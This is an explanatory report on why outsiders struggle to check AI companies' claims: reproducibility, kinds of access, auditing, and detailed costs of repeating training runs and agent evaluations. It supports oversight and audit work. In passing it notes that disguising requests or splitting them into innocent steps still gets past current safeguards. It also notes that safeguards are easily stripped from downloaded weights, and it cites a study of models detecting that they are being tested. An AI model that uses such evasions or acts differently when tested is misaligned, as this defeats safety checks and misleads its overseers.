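# Obstacles to independent scrutiny of large AI models: reproducibility, competition and auditability

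## What outside scrutiny of a large AI model requires

Independent scrutiny of an AI model means that people outside the company that built it check the company's claims about it. AI companies publish test scores, safety findings and statements about their training data, and customers, governments and researchers act on them. Three obstacles make these claims hard to check. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the work because they lack the data, the code or the computing power. The company has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. The finished product is also hard to examine, even with the company's permission, because the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood and the product keeps changing.

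### How a large model is made and sold

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. Its builders set up a network of simple processing units and adjust the strength of the connections between them until the output fits a very large body of examples, rather than writing rules for it. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and the weights together make up the model. Fitting a model to data from start to finish is called a training run. Companies do many training runs, including experiments they never release, and the one that produces the released model is called the final run.

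The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the model with smaller sets of examples, human judgements of its answers, and rewards for solving mathematics or programming problems correctly. During development they also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a series of these shows how the model's abilities developed.

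*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developers then trained the models on another 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on a further 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to teach them to handle long documents. Post-training followed, in several steps. An outsider who wants to know why the finished model behaves as it does may need to examine any of these stages.

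All of them use compute, the computing work of training, testing or running a model. Engineers measure compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are simple calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers), in chip-hours, or in money. FLOP per second is a different quantity that measures a chip's speed, although the two abbreviations are easy to confuse. Who can repeat a run depends largely on its price.

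Customers normally buy more than the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that screens inputs and outputs. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs. Others let anyone download the weights.

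### What there is to check

The simplest thing to check is a benchmark score, the result of a fixed test given to many models. An outsider needs the same questions, the same scoring method and the same version of the model. The same version can be hard to get because companies change models without renaming them and withdraw old versions, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They know of no closed provider that lets users fix an exact version, commits to keeping it available and gives users grounds to trust both promises. They also describe a problem they call credit assignment. There may be hidden instructions, filters and search tools between the user and the model, so a score obtained through a company's interface reflects the whole system, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it is due to the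 model. A score can also mislead if the test questions were in the training data, and an outsider without access to that data cannot be sure they weren't.

A single example is enough to refute a safety claim such as "our model never explains how to make a nerve agent". Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this purpose, because one recorded output proves that the system can produce such an explanation, whatever happens to the system afterwards. But no number of harmless answers can prove the claim true. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, worry most about false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. To make these rarer, evaluators want versions of the model without trained refusals or filters, a view of its internal activity, and more time.

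A statement about training data, such as "we did not use customers' messages", is also easier for an outsider to disprove than to confirm. People have extracted pieces of training text through an ordinary API, so an outsider may occasionally show that such a statement is false. Confirming it requires the data itself, or records of the data and some assurance that they are complete. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this the completeness problem: the auditor must establish that the company has left nothing important out of what it shows.

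Testing a research finding, such as that a certain kind of training data makes models better at reasoning, often requires more than the finished weights. Researchers may also need the data, the checkpoints and sometimes several runs of the same recipe from different random starting points to see whether the effect was due to chance.

### Reproducing, replicating and auditing

Scientists use the words "reproduce" and "replicate" for repeating a study, but they disagree about what each means. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a review of 34 definitions that found no agreed one. Some researchers treat the words as synonyms. Others say "reproduce" when a new team reuses the original data and code, and "replicate" when it looks for the same finding in new data. A third group reverses these two meanings.

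The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match usage outside computing. It announced the switch in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). The change affected even pure theory. *Stability is Stable* (2023) uses "replicability" for a mathematical property of algorithms that had been introduced the year before as "reproducibility".

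In *Reproducibility*, a paper urging governments to demand stricter standards of AI research, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) follow the older usage. They define replicability as an independent group getting the same result with artifacts it developed itself, in line with the original experimental setup, and reproducibility as getting the same findings with a modified method or dataset. They chose the word "reproducibility" because AI researchers already use it for their initiatives, such as the ML Reproducibility Challenge. Their usage is not entirely consistent, though, because they take mentions of GitHub, a site where researchers share code, as a rough measure of replicability, which makes more sense if replicating means rerunning the original team's code.

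From here on, this report uses ACM's current definitions of "reproduce" and "replicate". Reproducing a result means obtaining it again with the original team's methods, data and code. Replicating a finding means confirming it with independently built methods or data. Replication takes more work because somebody has to write the code from scratch, and *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes it as highly understudied.

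Desai and colleagues rank replication above reproduction as evidence, because a finding that survives a change of method is less likely to be an accident of the original method. That seems right for science in general. Checking whether a company reported its own test honestly, however, requires reproduction, because an independent test with different questions may give a different number even if nobody lied.

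An audit is a structured check of claims about a model or a company's practices, done by someone other than the developer. Some definitions, including the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also cover internal reviews. Auditors may rerun tests, but Brundage and colleagues also want them to read governance records, interview staff and see how the company allocates its compute because, they argue, some risks never show up in the public product. For example, a company might use a powerful model internally and never sell it.

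### Kinds of access and kinds of openness

Black-box access lets an outsider only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access exposes the model's weights and its internal activity, meaning the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Many authors call the range between the two grey-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides the range into steps: first the model's answer, then the scores it assigned to the possible answers, then the network's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

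An example from Michaelov and colleagues shows what even the second level of access adds. A camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something to make a substitute. A model that has learned something about the physical world should score "leaves" as more likely than "water". Anyone who can see the scores can compare the two words directly, while an outsider with black-box access sees only the word the model produced, which may be neither.

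Papers define these labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data and checkpoints as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for the access of a business that runs someone else's model and holds the usage logs but no internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts data, code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The narrower sense of white-box, which excludes training data, is more useful because a company can easily grant access to the weights and refuse access to the data. Charnock and colleagues likewise separate access to the model from information about it, and treat the time an evaluator gets as a third category.

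Companies hesitate to grant even the lower levels of access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used plain API access to work out hidden characteristics of a model and to distil it, which means training their own model on its outputs to give that model similar abilities.

Releasing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access to it. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most of them come without the training data or the code that produced them. A fully open model comes with both, and usually with checkpoints. The Olmo 3 release, for example, includes the data for every stage, the training and testing code, the training logs and all the intermediate checkpoints. An outsider can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model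 and test it apart from any filters, which removes the versioning and credit problems. Repeating the training also requires the training data and code, and a great deal of compute.

A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once people have copied them.

### One claim and three obstacles

If a company announced that its model refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time, that figure would depend on which requests were tested, what counted as a refusal, which version of the model was used, and whether its filters were on.

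If a company claims that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, an outsider with API access can write 100 such requests and count the refusals, but 100 is too few. If the true rate were 97%, the model would fail three times as often as the company claims, yet about one such test in five would find at most one failure and appear to support the claim. A thousand requests would distinguish 97% from 99% quite reliably.

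A larger sample doesn't correct for differences in the choice of requests. The company may have asked bluntly, while the outsider disguised the purpose or split a request into innocent-looking steps. Both methods still sometimes get past the safeguards of current systems. The outsider might then measure 94%, and both this figure and the company's could be correct. To check whether the company reported its figure honestly, someone has to reproduce it with the company's list of requests, scoring rule and model.

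The company could publish everything. Anyone with suitable hardware could then rerun the test, and a well-funded laboratory could even repeat the training. But rivals would get the recipe for free, and the 99% figure would no longer describe many of the copies in use, because users can strip safeguards out of downloaded weights fairly easily. The company could instead publish only the list of requests, but the list could end up in the next model's training data, and that model's score would then be poor evidence of how it handles requests that are not on the list.

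The company could instead admit a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement. They would see the list, the logs and perhaps the weights, and competitors would learn very little. Brundage and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement. They argue that many details are legitimately confidential, and that companies already open their books to financial auditors on similar terms. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that, limits on resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. A company therefore has a reason to restrict even friendly auditors. The public, meanwhile, cannot test the auditors' conclusion, and has to trust that they were competent, independent and free to report what they found.

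Their finding would also soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. If the company loosens a filter the week after the audit, the auditors' 99% applies only to the version they tested, which is no longer on sale.

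## What it costs to repeat a training run or test a finished model

Even if a company published its data, code and settings, anyone who wanted to repeat the training would have to pay for the chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimate the bill with a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

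The first term is the total number of operations in the run. Peak FLOP per second is the chip's top speed, which is 9.89×10¹⁴ for both the Nvidia H100 and the H800, a variant with slower connections between chips. No chip sustains its top speed for long, because it has to wait for data from its own memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the top speed that goes into useful work. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the bracket gives the useful operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the total operations by this figure gives the number of chip-hours. The last term is the rent.

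At 25% utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9×10¹⁷ useful operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 112 million chip-hours, which would cost about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour. With 50,000 chips, it would last about three months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times smaller, needs 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million, and 500 chips could finish it in the same three months. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4×10²⁴ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 about 5×10²⁶.

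The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions. Denain and Wu use a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For the 10²⁶ run, those ranges give:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 million | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |
| 25% | 112 million | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million |
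| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |

The table's highest cost for a given run is nearly five times its lowest. The 10²⁴ run, for example, costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. The rental prices used in the table may already be too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At 25% utilisation, those prices would raise the cost of the larger run to $308 million or $397 million.

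The cost of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for success, is harder to estimate. The model has to generate many attempts, and generating text uses less of the chips' capacity than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At $2 an hour, 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost between $2.8 million and $11 million using the first range, and between $5.6 million and $56 million using the second.

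Some developers cut costs by training with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Denain and Wu use a peak chip speed about 50% higher for MiniMax-M2, the one model in their sample whose developer reported doing this. The formula leaves out the cost of staff, data and any abandoned attempts.

### Estimates for named runs

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest training run it knows of. In a separate analysis, Epoch estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch calculated the cost from rental prices and also from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, and got the same figure both ways. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which rests largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls "often vague".

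At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the formula puts the cost of 5×10²⁶ FLOP at $1.1 billion, more than twice Epoch's estimate. The figures for operations and chip-hours are consistent only if the chips ran at about 57% of their top speed, well above Denain and Wu's range, or if xAI used a faster number format for part of the run. Either is possible, but an outsider budgeting to repeat Grok 4's training run could not tell whether it would cost about half a billion dollars or a billion.

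For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, so it skipped the first half of the formula and multiplied the number of chips by training time and hourly rent. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. The middle values give a cost of roughly $400 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion.

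GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. This partly explains why the cost of the most expensive run has risen more slowly than training costs in general. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, which is closer to a doubling each year. The chart covers only models for which Epoch has a cost estimate, so more expensive runs may be missing. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. No published estimate has reached that figure yet, though the uncertainty about Grok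 4's cost is wide enough to include it.

### Copying a recipe and finding one

These prices apply to someone who already knows exactly what to run. The original developer had to work that out first, which cost more than the run itself. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the last two being smaller Chinese companies that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

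The estimate was possible because both companies disclosed their R&D compute spending in their listing documents. Over four quarters, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu then used the formula to estimate the cost of the final runs of the models each company released, shifting the window by one quarter because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it. To see how much the result could vary, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with utilisation and price drawn at random from their ranges.

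MiniMax's share could change substantially, because a single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu point out that this overcorrects, because it removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves the experiments behind Hailuo in the denominator. Z.ai's spending figure covers fees paid to outside computing services but omits R&D on hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

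The OpenAI figure rests on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If it had assumed three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%, so final runs are a small part of OpenAI's spending under either assumption. The estimates cover only three companies, and the shares measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

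Taken literally, the shares imply that finding a recipe costs roughly three to nine times as much as running it once, but a newcomer would pay less, because part of the leader's R&D serves later models and the newcomer already knows that it can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some of them with several times less training compute. Some followers also save effort by distillation.

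Yet MiniMax and Z.ai were also followers, and they spent far more on experiments than on final runs. If public knowledge were a good substitute for the recipe, they should have spent a much larger share on final runs. MiniMax did spend a somewhat larger share on them than OpenAI, as expected of a company that can learn from the leaders, but Z.ai's share was not clearly different from OpenAI's.

The laboratories that built reasoning models after o1 replicated the finding that training of this kind produces better reasoning. They did not reproduce OpenAI's run, and their work could not show whether OpenAI had described its data or test scores honestly. An outsider would need the actual recipe to check that, and only people who have the recipe can do the work at the lower of the two costs.

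### Why one run is not enough

Suppose an outsider obtains the recipe, pays the $225 million and gets a model that scores two points lower than the original. The gap could come from chance, since training starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order. It could also come from a small mistake in the setup or something the company left out of its description. The outsider can't tell which from a single repeat.

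Testing a general claim about training takes even more runs. If a company says that adding computer code to the training data makes models better at reasoning, testing this means training one model with the code and another without it, and repeating both from several random starting points. Three starting points for each recipe would require six runs, which would cost about $13 million at 10²⁴ FLOP per run and $1.3 billion at 10²⁶.

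Doing the comparison with small models would save money. Six runs at 10²² FLOP would cost about $135,000 altogether. But some methods work better at larger scale. *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an innovation whose advantage grows with training compute. A small experiment could therefore miss a real effect or find one that fades as scale increases. Researchers usually test several sizes and look for a trend. Six runs at each of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $15 million, nine-tenths of it for the largest size, and applying the result to a model a hundred times bigger would still require extrapolation.

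### The price of testing a finished model

Testing costs far less than training, and for simple questions it costs almost nothing. A thousand requests are enough to distinguish a 99% refusal rate from a 97% one. If each request is 200 tokens long and each answer 800, the test costs about $21 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at the prices listed in *TraceBench* (2026) ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens). On the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7 it costs about $1. Models that reason at length before answering cost more, because providers charge for the reasoning as output. Another 5,000 tokens of reasoning per request would raise the cost on Claude to about $146.

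Testing costs more when the model acts as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. At each step the software typically sends the model the whole record of the task so far, so the operator pays for the early steps repeatedly. A task of 50 steps might start with 5,000 tokens of instructions and add 2,000 tokens at each step, 500 of them written by the model. The model would read 2.7 million tokens in total and write 25,000. At the Claude prices above, that is about $14 for one task and over $4,000 for a test of 300 tasks. With caching, providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. If that discount applied to everything the model had already seen, the cost would drop to about $2.40 a task, or $730 for all 300.

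Published costs are of the same order. *WebArena-Pro* (November 2026), a test of 300 web-browsing tasks, recorded costs of $166 for OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol, $386 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5, and about $800 for a general-purpose agent running on Claude Opus 4.7. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of medical patients, three attempts at each of 47 cases cost an estimated $770 with Claude Opus 5. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, at several hundred dollars, and through a version with images at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

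Costs add up because a study normally compares several models. *Video2World* (2026) tests coding agents on building interactive simulations from videos of robots. Running nine systems on all 222 videos would cost about $9,700 in API fees, plus 286 hours on a graphics chip to score the results. Two of the systems, which run on Anthropic models at about $14 a video each, account for almost two-thirds of the fees. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models can detect that they are being tested, includes an itemised estimate of $2,627 for repeating the work. Publishing such an estimate is unusually helpful, and the sum is modest for a safety study.

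The best-documented large bill is for Princeton University's *HAL*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents under the same conditions. Its first round covered nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at tasks, and cost about $40,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares this with other bills and finds that they vary enormously. One pass through GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829. Paying more did not reliably buy a better result. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 while another scored 42% for $171. An outside tester can't know which setup brings out a model's best without paying to try several, because any one setup, cheap or expensive, may understate what the model can do. *Efficient Benchmarking of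 AI Agents* (2026) gives a more typical figure, a median of about $800 to run one agent on eight HAL benchmarks.

Some researchers avoid API prices by using subscriptions. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past world events to test how well agents predict what came next, and its developers ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding plans at about $220 a month each. They guess that the same runs might have cost ten times as much through the API. Subscriptions help small teams but make them dependent on a discount that the company being tested can withdraw.

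The most expensive tests require a model to do machine-learning research. In PaperBench, an agent must replicate 20 published papers from scratch. The Hugging Face article puts the cost of one evaluation at about $9,500, most of it API fees for OpenAI's o1. It also notes that OpenAI made a cheaper version, which skips running the code, because many groups could not afford the full one. In a few fields, testing costs more than training. The Well is a collection of physics simulations for testing networks that predict things like fluid flow. Training one such network takes 12 hours on one chip, but the full test requires 80 training runs with different data and settings, which take 960 chip-hours and cost about $2,400.

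Fully open models can also be expensive to test, because every saved checkpoint is another model to test. Pythia, a family of small open models made for research, includes 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 models, or 2,464 in all. Testing all of them can cost more than the original pre-training did.

### Paying for repeated trials

Most of these bills cover one attempt at each task, but agents' results vary between attempts. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, the Hugging Face article reports an agent that succeeded 60% of the time on a single try but completed only 25% of tasks on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have completed under 2% of tasks all eight times. So the agent could do some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, and testers cannot tell which are which from one try at each.

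Running every evaluation eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of evaluating one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. HAL has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard while its team works on reliability. Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, already requires five attempts at each task.

The number of attempts needed to check a score depends on the precision required. A score of 60% on 300 tasks has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. An outsider confirming a company's score to within one point might need about 9,200 attempts, or about 31 passes through the 300 tasks. At *WebArena-Pro*'s prices, that would cost between $5,000 and $25,000 for one model. Repeating the same tasks would show whether the company reported its score accurately, but the outsider would have to write new tasks to find out how the model does beyond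 those 300.

Researchers have found ways to shrink question-and-answer tests. One method cuts a well-known exam from 14,000 questions to 100 while keeping scores within about 2%, and others reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 200 without much change in the ranking of models. According to the Hugging Face article, the best comparable reduction for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* instead stops an attempt once its outcome looks predictable. These shortcuts are useful for comparing models, but much less so for checking a safety claim, which may require catching a failure that happens once in several hundred attempts.

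The Hugging Face article argues that money now limits academics, government safety institutes and journalists before technical ability does. That seems true of a doctoral student, for whom a single GAIA run can exceed a year's travel budget. It is less convincing for a government institute, since even the $320,000 version of HAL, which covers nine models, would cost about 0.14% of a $225 million training run. The article also points out that several groups often pay for the same tests, and that publishing full logs would let them share results. This would save a good deal of money, although anyone who doubts the original tester would still want to rerun at least part of the test.

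### Do falling prices solve the problem?

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that, one might argue, anyone will soon be able to afford what only the leaders could afford before. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

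But GPT-5.6 Luna is a different model from o3, and somebody who wants to check a claim about o3 has to test o3. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and, following the same models from month to month, found that prices fell only about 10% a year. When Zhu adjusted for quality, as Roodman and Bye do in their own way, prices fell by about half each year. Outsiders testing the newest agents pay for completed tasks, and Zhu found no continuing fall in the price of those, because newer reasoning models use enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price of each one.

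In training, too, a cheaper model with the same score usually comes from a new recipe, while repeating an old run takes as many operations as it did the first time. Repeating a run therefore gets cheaper only as chips improve. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a $225 million run would still cost about $100 million after two years, and it would take more than eleven years to reach $2.2 million. These estimates assume that people who rent chips benefit from the improvement, but rents have risen lately. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer B200 chip cost $9.52 an hour at the end of November 2026, up 4.7% in a week, and that H100 prices had risen too.

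Cheaper AI helps with some of this work. A tester often needs a second model to grade the first one's answers, and this has become a trivial expense. Grading 300 tasks in *WebArena-Pro*'s coding-agent runs cost under $4, compared with $66 per paper in PaperBench. Scientists who want to understand how a certain ability arises can also study it in a model that costs a few million dollars to train, if a newer recipe produces the ability at that size. They can learn a lot about language models that way, but not whether a company told the truth about the model it is selling now. The leading companies' spending also keeps rising further beyond what an outsider could match. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That sum includes the cost of serving customers, but it would pay for about twenty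 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

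## How compute spending compares with researchers' pay

AI researchers earn some of the highest salaries in the technology industry, but their employers spend even more on compute. This ratio matters to outsiders because universities and charities mostly pay for people. A university can assemble a team with the skill and time for a project, but if the project also needs three dollars of compute for every dollar of salary, the team will run out of money long before it finishes.

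### Company accounts

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, using their listing documents, and of Anthropic, using reports in The Information, a technology news site.

| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 142 | 183 | 4,100 |
| Compute for serving customers | 38 | 9 | 2,700 |
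| Staff | 48 | 72 | 2,900 (includes all other costs) |
| Other | 86 | 48 | – |
| Total | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |
| R&D compute per dollar of staff costs | $2.96 | $2.54 | $1.41 or more |

MiniMax spent almost $3 on R&D compute for every dollar of staff costs, and Z.ai about $2.50. The staff figures cover all employees, including salespeople and administrators, so the ratio of R&D compute to researchers' pay alone must be higher. Z.ai's ratio is probably higher still because its compute figure leaves out work on hardware the company owns.

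Anthropic's ratio is much less certain. Epoch AI started from a projected loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. It subtracted $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers, and counted the remaining $2.9 billion as staff costs. But that remainder also includes marketing, offices, legal fees and other expenses. Staff made up 36% of non-compute spending at MiniMax and 60% at Z.ai. If Anthropic's share was between those two, it spent between $2.40 and $3.90 on R&D compute per dollar of staff costs. American AI salaries are higher than Chinese ones, though, so the true ratio may be closer to the minimum of $1.41, which assumes the whole remainder went to staff.

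Even that minimum depends on how the company counted stock pay, the shares employees receive as part of their compensation. Epoch AI tries to include it, but warns that the accounting methods are uncertain because the reports are second-hand. If the reported loss excluded stock pay, Anthropic's staff cost more than the table shows.

Total compute, including compute used to serve customers, made up 57% of spending at MiniMax, 62% at Z.ai and 70% at Anthropic. Each company spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

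Epoch AI left OpenAI out because reports of its finances were less clear. The journalist Ed Zitron has since published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Zitron thinks the Microsoft payment was most likely for training models, which is plausible because OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity from Microsoft. The other $8.59 billion had to cover researchers' salaries and stock, data, and any computing that OpenAI rented elsewhere. If Zitron is right about the payment, OpenAI spent at least $1.23 on R&D compute for each dollar of research pay.

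### Anthropic's prospectus

More recent figures come from Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, reports from the filings that compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. These totals cover both developing models and serving customers, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio for R&D alone.

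In the third quarter, Anthropic spent at least $1.70 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of staff costs. Its revenue was $16.96 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Of that, $9.86 billion went to compute and infrastructure, and about $2 billion was an unusual charge for matching donations. The remaining $5.7 billion or so covered staff and everything else.

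The same figures give a rough estimate of stock pay. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions. For the third quarter it was 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. The gap between that profit and the actual loss is $3.1 billion. Subtracting the $2 billion for donations leaves at most about $1.1 billion in stock pay, roughly a ninth of the quarter's compute bill.

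On this broad basis, the ratio of compute spending to pay is 2.3 in Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and 1.7 in the third quarter of 2026. The apparent fall could be an accounting difference, because leaving stock pay out of the 2026 costs raises the third-quarter ratio to about 2.2.

Compute also seems to affect Anthropic's results more than pay does. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the fall from a $974 million second-quarter operating profit to expensive computing capacity rented at short notice. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, include $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, almost 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized compute spending. Unless Anthropic's other costs grow just as fast, the ratio will rise.

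### An earlier estimate

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated the development costs of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. They counted compute for both experiments and the final training run, and pay for the people who worked on each model. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, and hardware and energy made up the rest. Developers therefore spent between $1.00 and $2.40 on compute for every dollar they spent on staff. Without stock pay, the staff share fell to between 19% and 33%.

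The Chinese companies' ratios are higher than that range, even though their staff figures include people who do no research. Compute spending could have grown faster than pay since 2024, but lower Chinese salaries could also explain the difference. The American figures are too rough to distinguish between these explanations. Cottier and colleagues estimated that compute already cost at least as much as research staff, and no later account finds that staff cost more.

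### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

Researchers now use some of the compute for work they used to do themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how its research staff use coding agents to write code, run experiments and fix errors. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (running a finished model) a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure.

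The August figures were soon out of date. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), an account of the company's November update, gives a median of $2,400 a day for October, or $600,000 a year. This fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI. The heaviest users were spending as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, which would be $5.75 million a year. Because usage is changing so fast, the annual sums reflect the rate of spending at one moment and are poor forecasts.

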